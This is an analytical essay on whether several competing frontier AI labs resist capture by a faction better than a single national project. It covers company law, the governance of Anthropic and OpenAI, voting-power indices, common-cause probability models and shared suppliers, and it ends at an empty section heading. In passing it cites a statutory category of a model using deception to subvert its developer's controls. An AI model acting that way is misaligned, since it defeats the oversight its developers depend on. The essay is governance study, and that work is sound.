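# Concentrated control inside frontier AI labs and the risk that a few executives could be captured

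## Why several private labs are thought harder to capture than one

A few private companies train the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX. These systems could become a source of great military, economic and political power, so people who study AI governance ask who might gain control of them, and whether the way a country organises its AI development makes gaining control easier or harder. One arrangement under discussion is a single national project, in which a government-backed body does all of a country's most advanced AI development. The alternative is competition among several companies, which is roughly what the United States has now.

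One argument for keeping several companies is that a faction that wants advanced AI for its own ends would have more to capture. The faction might be a president's inner circle, a foreign government or a group within the industry. It would need to capture only one organization if that organization did all the development, but if five companies did it, capturing one would leave four others with comparable systems, staff who understand them, and their own reasons to expose or resist the takeover. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a Forethought research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, describes the benefit as "more independent centers of power" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks).

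The number of companies may overstate how hard they are to capture, because a faction has to win over the people who control them. If each of five companies has one person in charge, the faction needs five people. That is not obviously more than it would need in a national project whose board, responsible minister and legislative committee could each block a decision.

Commentators often remark on how few people might control the leading AI labs. The Economist's *Could AI's leading men become as powerful as Ford or Rockefeller?* introduces the five most important people in AI by first name alone: Dario (Amodei, of Anthropic), Demis (Hassabis, of Google DeepMind), Elon (Musk), Mark (Zuckerberg, of Meta) and Sam (Altman, of OpenAI). Fame is a poor guide to control, though, since Hassabis runs a subsidiary of Alphabet, which can replace him. Amodei, at least, shares the worry about concentrated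 power. In a podcast interview that Angelo reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (2026), he said that power in the industry had concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident".

### Capture, theft and lobbying

A frontier developer, or lab, is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability to date. Lawmakers need something easier to measure. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, uses the amount of computation in training. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) gives the threshold as more than 10^26 floating-point operations, or arithmetic steps. A fixed threshold is easy to check, but it tracks the frontier less well as computing gets cheaper and more companies cross it. Capability relative to the leading labs matters more for questions about capture, because a company far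 behind them may be unable to act as a check on them.

Capturing a lab means gaining lasting power, openly or secretly, to direct its most important decisions for one's own ends. (This differs from "regulatory capture", in which an industry wins over the agency that regulates it.) A captor can replace the people in charge, for instance by buying a majority of the votes and installing new directors. A captor can also co-opt the people already there by winning them over or compelling them. Co-option is harder to notice because the same people hold the same jobs and give orders through the usual channels.

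Theft of a model is a separate danger. A thief who takes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training and needs to run, has a copy of one model at one date, whereas a captor has the company that makes the next one, along with its data centres, researchers and access to users. Encryption and access controls work against people who lack permission, but a chief executive can give permission. SB 53 shows how far lawmakers have focused on outsiders and accidents. Mayer Brown (2025) lists the four kinds of "critical safety incident" in the act: unauthorized access to, modification of or removal of a frontier model's weights that results in death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that comes to pass; loss of control of a model that causes death or injury; and a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls. None of the four describes a change in who directs the developer.

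Lobbying differs from capture because the person being lobbied remains free to refuse. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) recounts that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei each published detailed proposals for regulating frontier AI within about five weeks in the summer of 2026. Anyone could read the proposals, and legislators could ignore them. In the same weeks, Axios adds, the federal government also put pressure on labs, intervening twice to restrict or delay access to frontier models. Such an order is not capture either, so long as it limits a particular decision and the company can contest it. It comes closer to capture if officials can use the threat of further orders to steer what the lab does in general. The distinction is not sharp, and someone trying to capture a lab would have good reason to make each step look like ordinary regulation or persuasion.

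### How the law divides control of a company

Whether a few people really direct a lab depends first on company law. The rules below come from Delaware law, which governs many large American companies. Other states have equivalents of the central provision, according to Open Casebook, an online collection of law teaching materials.

Shareholders elect directors, directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive, and executives run the business. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* provisions, a company's affairs are "managed by or under the direction of" its board. Shareholders cannot give a chief executive orders and generally cannot fire one. *Removing Directors in Private Companies by Written Consent?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2018) describes a case in which shareholders tried to fire a chief executive by written consent. The court held the consent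 ineffective because only the board had the power to hire and fire officers.

Shareholders can change the board. Holders of a majority of the votes can ordinarily remove any or all of the directors without giving a reason. Directors have no such power over each other, as Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* explains. If directors serve staggered terms, however, shareholders normally need cause to remove one. A company's charter can also give one class of shares the right to elect certain directors, and then only that class can remove them without cause.

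Under these rules, a board can dismiss a chief executive who holds most of the votes, but that executive can then vote out and replace the directors, and the new board can reverse the dismissal. Directors know this, which is presumably why such contests are rare.

Where nobody holds a majority of the votes, the board matters more, but a few people can still be enough to control a decision. By default, a majority of directors makes a quorum, and a majority of those present can act. On a board of seven, four directors can therefore hold a meeting and three can carry a vote, unless the company's own rules demand more. Directors also rely on executives for much of their information. Delaware law fully protects a director who relies in good faith on reports from the company's officers, which is sensible for ordinary business but less reassuring if the officers are the problem. Courts don't often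 step in either. State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* describes their approach as deference to directors who act "loyally and carefully".

Dual-class shares are the usual way for founders to keep a majority of votes after selling most of the company. Some shares carry more votes than others, most commonly ten to one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Dual Class Stock* (2021). If a founder holds a fraction f of all shares, each with ten votes, and everyone else's shares carry one vote, the founder has a majority when 10f > 1 − f, which means f must be more than 1/11, or a little over 9%. At twenty to one, which some firms use, the founder needs just under 5%.

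Supporters of dual-class shares say they let founders pursue a long-term plan without pressure from the stock market or unwanted takeover bids. Critics say they entrench managers whom other shareholders would otherwise remove. An outsider cannot capture such a company by buying control on the open market, but one who wins over the founder need not worry that other shareholders will outvote the founder later. Some companies have a "sunset" clause that turns all shares into one class after a set number of years, or when the founder dies or retires. According to a Council of Institutional Investors count cited by the Congressional Research Service, 51% of newly public dual-class firms had a time-based sunset in the first half of 2021, up from 26% in 2017.

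Other arrangements can produce the same result as unequal share classes. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Misalignment Under the Radar* reviews nine, among them side agreements with favoured shareholders and irrevocable rights to vote employees' shares. Working out who controls a lab therefore requires reading its agreements as well as its list of shareholders.

A controlled company is a listed company in which one holder or group has most of the votes for directors. Stock exchanges exempt these companies from some board independence rules, including the requirement that most directors be independent of the company. The exemption removes an outside check in the companies where one person or group is hardest to outvote.

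A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company both have this form, as Stokel-Walker notes in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). Outsiders have little means of enforcing this duty. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions, directors owe no duty to members of the public on account of the stated purpose. They meet the balancing requirement if a decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Only shareholders can sue over it, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less.

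Being a public benefit corporation does make a difference when someone tries to buy the company. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company who decide to sell control must generally seek the best price. In July 2026 a Delaware court held that it could not apply that standard to a public benefit corporation, according to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). The board of such a lab therefore has a stronger legal basis for turning down a rich bidder whose purposes it distrusts, but it also has more freedom to favor a bidder it likes. How much protection this discretion provides depends on who the directors are and who chose them.

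### The doubt as an argument

The case against relying on the number of labs has five premises:

1. Only a few developers are at the frontier.
2. In each, a handful of people direct the company, and nobody can readily remove them.
3. A captor can win those people over or compel them.
4. One actor could do this to enough of the companies before the rest respond.
5. The companies would then do as their heads ordered.

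If all five hold, several labs protect against capture little better than one does.

How many developers count as frontier developers depends on how far behind a company can be and still be a useful check on the others. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* page reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. A rival six months behind a captured lab could still detect and counter much of what that lab did if progress is slow, but six months might be too long if AI systems are rapidly improving their successors.

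The second premise depends on both legal powers and what happens when someone tries to use them. OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but he was back within days. Conversely, a founder who cannot be outvoted might still depend on senior researchers who could leave. Outsiders find this hard to judge. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that companies do not have to make much about their governance public.

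An executive who cannot be won over may still be coerced, or vice versa. Money means little to billionaires, but they may own other businesses that a government can damage. Executives need not be corrupt to be captured. Some might cooperate because they believe that the captor's cause is right, or that a rival would cooperate if they refused.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. Even if each lab were easy to capture on its own, having several would still offer protection if a captor had to capture them one at a time, in view of the others. The argument also depends heavily on how many labs count as "enough". One chief executive who refuses to cooperate can stop a captor who needs every leading lab. But if the captor needs only the leader, because it is far enough ahead to ignore everyone else, the other labs offer no protection. And when several labs are close to taking the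 lead, the captor has several chances to pick the right one.

The last premise is that a chief executive usually needs many people to carry out an order, and some of them may refuse or talk to a journalist. AI could weaken that check by doing the work itself. Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, raises this problem for autonomous weapons. He fears there could be too few "fingers on the button", so that one person or a handful could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He also ranks AI companies among the actors who might misuse AI to seize power, below several kinds of government, and thinks ordinary corporate governance is "unlikely to be up to the task" of governing them. He suggests that companies might publicly commit, among other things, not to let single individuals use large amounts of computing power in unaccountable ways.

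## What makes a decision point independent, and how to count them

How many people a captor must win over depends on who inside each company can give an order and who can stop it.

A decision point is a person or body that can decide, or block, what a lab does with its most capable systems. Examples include a chief executive who can order a model's release and a board committee that can halt it. A researcher who can only argue against the release is not a decision point. Decision points differ by decision, since the person who can release a model may have no power to sell the company.

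A decision point is independent if its capture does not make the capture of the others more likely. One way to test this is to imagine learning that a faction has captured lab A, but not how. If this gives no reason to worry more about lab B, the two labs are independent. One reason to worry would be that capturing A helps the faction capture B, for instance if A's models are good at breaking into B's computers. Another is that the pressure that worked on A, such as a threat from a government that regulates both labs, may have worked on B too. A's capture could also make B's less likely, if it became public and put B's staff on guard.

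### Companies, people and decision points

People often confuse the number of companies, the number of people who can direct them, and the number of independent decision points. Counting people starts with the smallest controlling group, the fewest people who can together direct a lab without anyone inside it being able to overrule them.

In an invented example with five labs, one person controls each of the first two, three people control the third, and four people control each of the last two. A captor who wants all five labs needs 1 + 1 + 3 + 4 + 4 = 13 people. A captor who wants any three needs only the five people who control the first three, and a captor who wants any one lab needs only one person. These totals can be smaller if somebody belongs to two of the groups.

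At Anthropic, for example, the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of general shareholder votes through an entity called Founder LLC. The LLC votes as a majority of its members choose, so any four of them control its vote (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). Four is therefore the smallest group that can control an ordinary shareholder vote at Anthropic, though not everything the company does.

The size of a group is only a rough guide to how hard it is to capture. One stubborn founder may be harder to win over than a committee of ten. Members of a group may also be so close that persuading one makes the next much easier to persuade. Anthropic's seven co-founders, for example, include a brother and sister, Dario and Daniela Amodei. The co-founders' closeness might make them quicker to warn each other about an approach from outside, or it might mean that the same approach persuades them all.

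### Directing, blocking and what happens in practice

The power to direct a lab differs from the power to block its actions, as OpenAI's rules for releasing models show. As Stokel-Walker describes them, an internal group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, but the chief executive or a designated alternative decides whether the model is safe enough to release. A Safety and Security Committee within OpenAI's non-profit parent can halt a release, even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds, but cannot order one. A captor therefore needs the chief executive to act and the committee to do nothing to get a dangerous model released, but needs only one of them to hold a model back.

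Requiring more votes to pass a motion makes a board harder to take over but easier to paralyse. On a board of seven where everyone votes, a simple majority rule means that four people can pass a motion and four can defeat it. If a motion needs five votes, three people can defeat it, and if it needs all seven, one person can defeat it.

A supermajority rule can protect a lab by making a dangerous motion harder to pass, but it can also expose the lab by making it harder to stop something dangerous. If a safety committee of seven needs five votes to halt a release, a captor can block the halt by winning over three members. If any one member can call a halt, the captor has to win over all seven.

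Formal power is what law, a charter or a contract allows someone to do, while actual power is what they could achieve if they tried. OpenAI's board had the formal power to dismiss Altman and used it, but could not make the dismissal last.

A vacant seat can leave a body without the board majority it has the right to choose. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, has the right to choose four of Anthropic's seven directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the board in early October 2026, before the company listed its shares. One of the Trust's four seats was vacant, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break ties unless he had a conflict of interest. If the six directors had split according to who elected them, the vote would have been three against three, and Amodei would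 have decided it.

The documents may also leave a power unassigned. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen anything in Anthropic's prospectus that explicitly requires deferring to the board on whether to release a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Whoever runs the company day to day will probably make that decision, unless the board insists on making it.

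When two boards share members, it makes more sense to count each person once than to count the boards. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit parent, appoints every director of OpenAI's commercial company, but according to Fortune (2026), nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board. A captor who wins over most of the people on both boards has captured both the company's board and the body that appoints it.

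### Measuring the power of a vote

Percentages of votes are a poor measure of formal power. If three shareholders hold 49%, 26% and 25%, the largest has almost twice as many votes as either of the others. But any two of the three can pass a motion, so the largest shareholder needs an ally just as much as the smallest does.

The Banzhaf index measures this. Lionel Penrose invented it in 1946, and it is named after John Banzhaf, who later developed it independently. The calculation starts with every combination of voters that has enough votes to pass a motion. A voter is critical in a combination when their switching sides would make the motion fail. A voter's index is the number of combinations in which they are critical, divided by the sum of these counts for all voters.

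With holdings of 49, 26 and 25, four combinations win: the three pairs and all three voters together. Both members of each pair are critical, but nobody is critical when all three vote yes, because any two would be enough. Each voter therefore holds two of the six critical positions and has an index of one third.

If the largest holder gains two percentage points, the holdings become 51, 25 and 24. Four combinations win again: the largest holder alone, with either of the others, and with both. The largest holder is critical in all four and the others in none, so the three indices are 1, 0 and 0.

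The same reasoning applies to anyone who holds 50.1% of the votes under simple majority rule. Every combination that includes this holder wins, and every combination without it loses because it has at most 49.9%. The holder therefore decides every vote and has an index of 1. Everyone else has an index of zero, however many there are and however well they organise.

Founder LLC is in this position in Anthropic's general shareholder votes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes the company's warning that public shareholders generally cannot affect the outcome "regardless of how they vote". A simple yes-or-no calculation leaves out one exception. If no majority of the co-founders agrees, the LLC's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. Seven people voting yes or no always produce a majority, so this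 would require an abstention, a departure or a choice among more than two options.

Whether a shareholder has an index of zero depends on the voting rule as well as on the holdings. If a motion needs two thirds of the votes and two shareholders hold 50.1% and 49.9%, both must vote for it to pass. Each is critical in the only winning combination, so each has an index of one half. The larger holder can still block every motion, but can no longer pass one alone.

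A holder can also come very close to full control with much less than half the votes. For example, one shareholder might have 40% of the votes and sixty others 1% each. If each of the sixty votes yes or no at random, the large holder decides the result unless at most 10 or at least 51 of them vote yes, which has a chance of about one in ten million.

Real shareholders do not vote at random. They read the same news and sometimes organise against management, and sixty who agree could outvote the holder of 40%. The Shapley–Shubik index, the main alternative, has the same weakness. It measures how often each voter tips the motion into passing, across every possible order of voters. It also gives 1 to a holder of 50.1% and zero to the rest. Both indices measure only formal voting power, so they don't cover the everyday orders a chief executive can give without a vote.

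### Three hard cases

Two labs with the same owner count as one independent decision point if the owner can dismiss both chief executives. Anyone who captures the owner controls both labs. Capturing one of the chief executives gives control of only one lab, and only until the owner notices and replaces that executive.

The answer changes if the owner has money in both labs but votes in only one. Google has its own lab and is also one of the main holders of a class of Anthropic shares that, according to Lichtenberg, carry no votes except where the law requires them. This stake gives Google a reason to care what Anthropic does, but it doesn't let Google replace Anthropic's directors. A large investor may still have influence in other ways, such as through a supply contract.

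Suppose two labs have different owners and dislike each other, but both rely on the same company for chips. The supplier can block both by refusing to deliver. It has no formal power to tell either lab what to do, but threatening to stop deliveries could have much the same effect. How well the threat works depends on how soon the labs would run short, whether another supplier could step in, and whether the supplier could afford to lose both customers.

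Whether two labs are independent depends on how someone might try to capture them. For the two labs here, bribing one chief executive does nothing to the rival, but capturing their shared supplier puts pressure on both at once.

Anthropic roughly fits the case of a lab whose trustees and founders can each block the other. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Trust generally elects and removes the majority of directors, while Founder LLC holds 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors. Popular AI (2026) observes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that adding these two powers together as if they were shares of one vote would be a mistake.

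Who can block whom depends on the decision. A merger normally needs the approval of both the board and the shareholders. Either the directors chosen by the Trust or the founders could refuse it, so someone would have to win over both to force a merger through, but only one to prevent it.

Ordinary business does not go to a shareholder vote, so the founders cannot use their 50.1% to block it. According to Popular AI, the filing denies the Trust any authority over daily management or strategy, so the Trust influences the company mainly by choosing directors and giving advice. For an order that takes effect the same day, the relevant decision point is the chief executive. The Trust could replace directors, who could then replace the chief executive, but that takes time.

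The balance between the two sides can change, and outsiders have had trouble working out how. Before the listing, converting the Trust's special stock into ordinary shares required the Trust's consent and a supermajority of several other classes of stock, according to loops. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the later filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. On that reading, the employees could stop the founders from removing this check. A few days before the filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German-language version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the Trust could block important decisions under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed.

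The ability to block each other would not by itself make the trustees and founders independent. The founders helped select the initial trustees, which Frazier told Stokel-Walker could help preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. It seems likely to do some of both. An offer of money that tempted a founder would not automatically reach a trustee with no stake in the company. But an argument that the mission required cooperating with some faction might persuade both, because the founders presumably looked for trustees who shared their view of the mission.

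### What a common cause does to the odds

Engineers have long faced a version of this problem. They install spare pumps and generators so that one failure will not disable a system, but a single flood or maintenance error can disable all of them. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, define common-cause failures as multiple failures with a shared cause, and explain that they can defeat the purpose of redundancy. The nuclear industry led work on methods for estimating them, starting with a reactor safety study in 1975.

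The simplest method is the beta-factor model, in which a fraction β of each component's chance of failure comes from a cause it shares with the others. As PTC's *Beta Factor Model* explains, the model assumes that all the components in a group fail together whenever the common cause occurs. The same arithmetic works for labs, with capture in place of failure.

Suppose there are five labs, each with a 10% chance of capture over some period. All the probabilities in this example are invented. In the first case, the labs are independent.

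- The chance that all five escape is 0.9⁵ = 0.590, so the chance that at least one falls is 1 − 0.590 = 0.410, or 41%.
- The chance that exactly three fall is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.0081, because there are ten ways to choose three labs from five. The chance of exactly four is 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 = 0.00045, and the chance of five is 0.1⁵ = 0.00001. These add up to 0.00856, so three or more fall with a probability of about 0.9%.
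- The chance that all five fall is 0.00001, or 0.001%.

Now keep each lab's total risk at 10%, but let half of it come from a common cause that takes all five. The common cause has a 5% chance of occurring. If it does not occur, each lab still faces a separate risk q, which has to bring its total to 10%:

1 − 0.95 × (1 − q) = 0.10, so q = 1 − 0.90/0.95 = 0.0526.

- All five labs escape only if the common cause does not occur and none of them falls separately. The chance is 0.95 × 0.9474⁵ = 0.725, so at least one falls with a probability of 27.5%.
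- Without the common cause, the chance that three or more fall separately is 0.00135, by the same calculation as before with 0.0526 in place of 0.1. The total is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00135 = 0.0513, or 5.1%.
- All five fall with a probability of 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526⁵, which is 5.0% to any reasonable precision.

| Outcome (invented probabilities) | Independent labs | Half of each lab's risk shared |
| --- | --- | --- |
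| At least one lab falls | 41% | 27.5% |
| Three or more fall | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| All five fall | 0.001% | 5.0% |

Each lab is still no easier to capture, but the chance of losing all five has risen about 5,000-fold. If we learn that one lab has been captured, the risk to any other stays at 10% when the labs are independent, but jumps to about 53% with the shared cause, because that cause may well have led to the first capture.

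The change can also be expressed as the number of independent labs that would give the same protection against losing the whole field. If each independent lab has a 10% risk of being captured, the probability that all n are captured is 0.1ⁿ. This equals 5% when n is about 1.3, so the five labs give as much protection against this danger as about 1.3 independent ones.

Adding more labs of the same kind helps little after the second. The chance of losing every lab is 10% with one lab, 5.3% with two and 5.01% with three. It can't fall below 5%, because every new lab is exposed to the same common cause. But if five labs shared that cause and a sixth had a separate, independent 10% risk, the chance of losing all six would be 0.5%. Having at least one lab with a different government, supplier or set of backers from the rest therefore matters more than the number of labs.

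More labs can also make things worse. If one captured lab is enough to do the harm, what matters is the chance that at least one is captured. For independent labs, this rises from 10% with one lab to 41% with five and 65% with ten. A common cause ruins the protection against every lab being captured, but it lowers the chance that at least one is, to 27.5% with five labs and 45% with ten, because captures then tend to happen together.

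Between these extremes, a captor might need to capture most of the labs. The chance of that with five labs is 5.1%, even with the common cause, compared with 10% for a single lab, provided that each of the five is as hard to capture as the single lab would have been. Which threshold is realistic depends on how far apart the labs are in capability and on what the captor wants to do.

The same calculation applies to people inside a lab. Suppose each of seven founders has a 10% chance of being won over and a captor needs four of them. If the founders are independent, the captor has a 0.27% chance of success. If half of each founder's risk comes from a cause that reaches all seven, the chance is again about 5.0%. Needing four people instead of one protects strongly against separate bribes, but much less against an argument or threat that works on the whole group.

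The model is crude. A real common cause might capture three labs and leave two, and engineers have more detailed models for such partial failures. The model also ignores the order of events, so it cannot show how capturing one lab might help the captor take the next or alert the others.

A bigger problem is that engineers can estimate β for pumps from past breakdowns, but there is no comparable record of captured frontier labs. Pumps also fail without anyone trying to make them fail, whereas a captor would look for a pressure that works on several labs at once, since that takes less effort than capturing them one by one. This is a reason to expect the shared part of the risk to be larger than it would be if captures happened by accident.

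### The effective number of labs

Counting every lab as one also ignores size. Political scientists have the same difficulty with party systems, where a parliament may contain ten parties but only two that matter. They use an "effective number", which can be borrowed for labs:

effective number = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²),

where each s is one lab's share of the total. Squaring the shares gives large labs more weight. If five labs have 20% each, the sum of squares is 5 × 0.04 = 0.20, and the effective number is 5. If their shares of computing power are instead 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5% (again invented), the sum is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.0225 + 0.01 + 0.0025 = 0.285, and the effective number is about 3.5.

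The result depends on what the shares measure. Computing power, revenue and number of users could each give a different answer, and none is the same as capability. A lab with 5% of the computing power might have a model nearly as good as the leader's.

The formula also does not account for who controls the labs. Suppose one person owns the two largest labs in the example with unequal shares. Treating them as one lab with a 70% share raises the sum of squares to 0.525 and cuts the effective number from 3.5 to 1.9. This correction is easy when the owner is known, but there is no equally simple one for a shared supplier or a government that can threaten all five labs. The formula still gives five equal labs an effective number of 5 when they are all exposed to the same threat.

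The effective number of labs can hide a dominant lab, even when the shares are right and the owners are separate. If one lab has 50% of the computing power and fifty labs have 1% each, the effective number is 3.9, almost the same as for four equal labs. But a captor who takes the largest lab gets half of all the computing power, compared with a quarter if there are four equal labs.

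## How many frontier developers there are and what ties them together

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the most capable AI models that people outside the labs can use. The testing company Artificial Analysis combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge into one score. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led in mid-November, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). The research group Epoch AI merges results from many benchmarks into its own index. Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on that index, five points above GPT-6 Astra, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. GPT-6.2 Astra came out a few days later, and it and Fable 5.2 now top the index, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra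 at real work?* (2026).

Meta, SpaceX (which owns xAI, the Elon Musk lab that makes Grok), Amazon and several Chinese developers trail these three. The Chinese company Moonshot AI makes Kimi K3.1 Pro, currently the best model with downloadable weights.

The ranking of frontier developers changes quickly. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic first, and Anthropic and OpenAI held all of the top five positions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) shows Google taking the lead by one point a day later. Within three weeks Anthropic was first again. Until the end of September, Google had gone more than seven months without releasing a closed model above its cheaper "Flash" range, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) ranked SpaceX level with OpenAI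 in August, behind only Anthropic, but by late October SpaceX had no model in the top five.

Which lab leads also depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, cybersecurity and finance. Even within the October version of the Artificial Analysis index, models from five companies each came first on at least one of the nine tests. Someone who wants to capture the best lab has one target on any given day, but can't be sure it will still be the best a month later.

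### The count at different cut-offs

How well other labs could check a captured leader depends on how far behind they are. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag of open-weight models in days, looking back to the first day on which a publicly available closed model matched or beat the open-weight model's score. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

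The same calculation gives a rough estimate for Google and OpenAI. Their newest models score higher on the Artificial Analysis index than any model from before Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, so both companies were less than a month behind in early December.

| Furthest a company may be behind the best public model | Companies that qualify, early December 2026 | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
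| Not behind at all | Anthropic | 1 |
| Three months | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | 3 |
| Six months | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Moonshot, Amazon; probably SpaceX and Meta | 5 to 7 |

Moonshot misses the three-month cutoff by about two days, so the count could as easily be four as three. The evidence for SpaceX and Meta is weaker, because nobody has published the same calculation for them. In August, SpaceX's Grok 4.6 scored one point below Claude Fable 5, which Amazon has only just matched. SpaceX has since released a successor. In October, that successor and Meta's Muse Wonder both beat Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on one test of long office tasks, though neither came near it overall.

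Changing the test can move a company across these lines. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported on 23 October that Kimi had scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, ahead of OpenAI's and Google's best models and three points behind Anthropic's. Four days later, Artificial Analysis released a new version of the index, on which Kimi scored 46, 12 points behind the leader. In the new version, 60% of the score comes from tests with private questions or answers, which may have removed an advantage for models whose developers had trained with the public tests in mind. The new version also gives more weight to difficult science, where Kimi was weakest.

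All these figures describe released models. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and a captor inside a lab would have access to those. If the leader keeps its best model private for several months, a rival that looks three months behind could be six months behind, unless it is also withholding a better model.

Three seems the safest number to use when judging whether other labs could stop a captured leading lab, since those three have repeatedly caught up with one another within weeks. Counting five to seven is reasonable only if progress is fairly slow. Either count supports the argument's first premise, that there are few frontier developers.

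### Whether open-weight models count

Releasing an open-weight model may seem to create thousands of new decision points, since anyone with enough hardware can run it. Open-weight models are close enough behind closed ones to take this seriously. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026, and several of the flagship releases that Raschka examined were two to six months behind at launch. The lag is longer in cybersecurity, where Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* identifies GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best open-weight model.

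Unlike access to a closed model, released weights can't be taken back. Someone who captured Moonshot tomorrow would control its next model but not the copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro already on other people's computers. Open weights therefore set a minimum level of AI capability available to everyone else, and a captor would need to be well above that level to dominate them.

The minimum AI capability available to attackers and defenders can be quite high. Bogaart and colleagues report that, in a controlled test, GLM-5.3 broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser without human help, for about $1,000 each. It did this by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. Defenders could use the same skill to find weaknesses before a captured lab does, but someone trying to capture a lab could also use it to break in.

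Downloading a model still does not make its users decision points. They can't make the next model without a developer's data, staff and computing power, and they may struggle to run even the current one at scale. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* that Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. The organisations best placed to host such a model for millions of people are large cloud companies, including Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which are already part of the field.

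The supply of new open models also depends on a few choices, since a developer can keep its next weights private and a government can restrict their use. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that the US government debated a ban in the summer and decided against it. Moonshot and Amazon therefore each count as a developer, but their users do not. Those users can keep the capabilities of the last release, which insures them against falling completely behind.

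### Chips, cloud computing and rivals as suppliers

The frontier labs depend on many of the same suppliers. Nvidia sells chips to most of them. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, which Broadcom produces. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates the most advanced chips for both Nvidia and Google, so a blockade of Taiwan or a long stoppage at TSMC would disrupt the chip supply of nearly every lab at once.

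A chip supplier can refuse to deliver, but the chips already in a data centre keep working. The damage grows with time because the industry is expanding quickly. Bogaart and colleagues report that additions of AI computing capacity grow about 2.5-fold a year. If a lab's total capacity would have grown at the same rate, a year without deliveries leaves it with 40% (1/2.5) of the capacity it would otherwise have had. That is a serious threat to a company trying to stay within three months of the leader, though it would have some months to look for another supplier or go to the press.

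A cloud provider can harm a lab much sooner, because it owns the machines and can switch off the lab's access. OpenAI relied on Microsoft for almost all its computing until early 2025 and has since signed contracts with several other providers. Anthropic uses Amazon's and Google's chips as well as Nvidia's, and in November 2025 it agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Buying from several providers makes a lab less vulnerable to any one of them, but it also gives Amazon, Google and Microsoft each some hold over more than one lab.

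Some of these suppliers compete with the labs that buy from them. SpaceX's IPO filing in May 2026 disclosed a contract to supply Anthropic with computing power for $1.25 billion a month, as reported in Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out*. SpaceX also owns xAI, and Musk holds a large majority of SpaceX's votes. The contract gives him no say over Anthropic's models or directors. If SpaceX broke the contract, Anthropic could sue, but it would need replacement computers immediately, and a court might take years to award damages.

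SpaceX also depends on the contract, which at $15 billion a year is worth about 80% of its 2025 revenue of $18.67 billion. It would therefore be reluctant to cut off the customer in an ordinary business dispute. But someone who had captured Musk might not care about the money, and neither might a government that had promised to cover the loss. Whoever captured Musk would control one frontier developer and could threaten another, so the two are less independent than their separate ownership implies.

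The location of their hardware also ties frontier developers together. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Whoever controls the American government therefore has legal authority over the places where most of the computers are, whichever company owns them.

### Shares in one another

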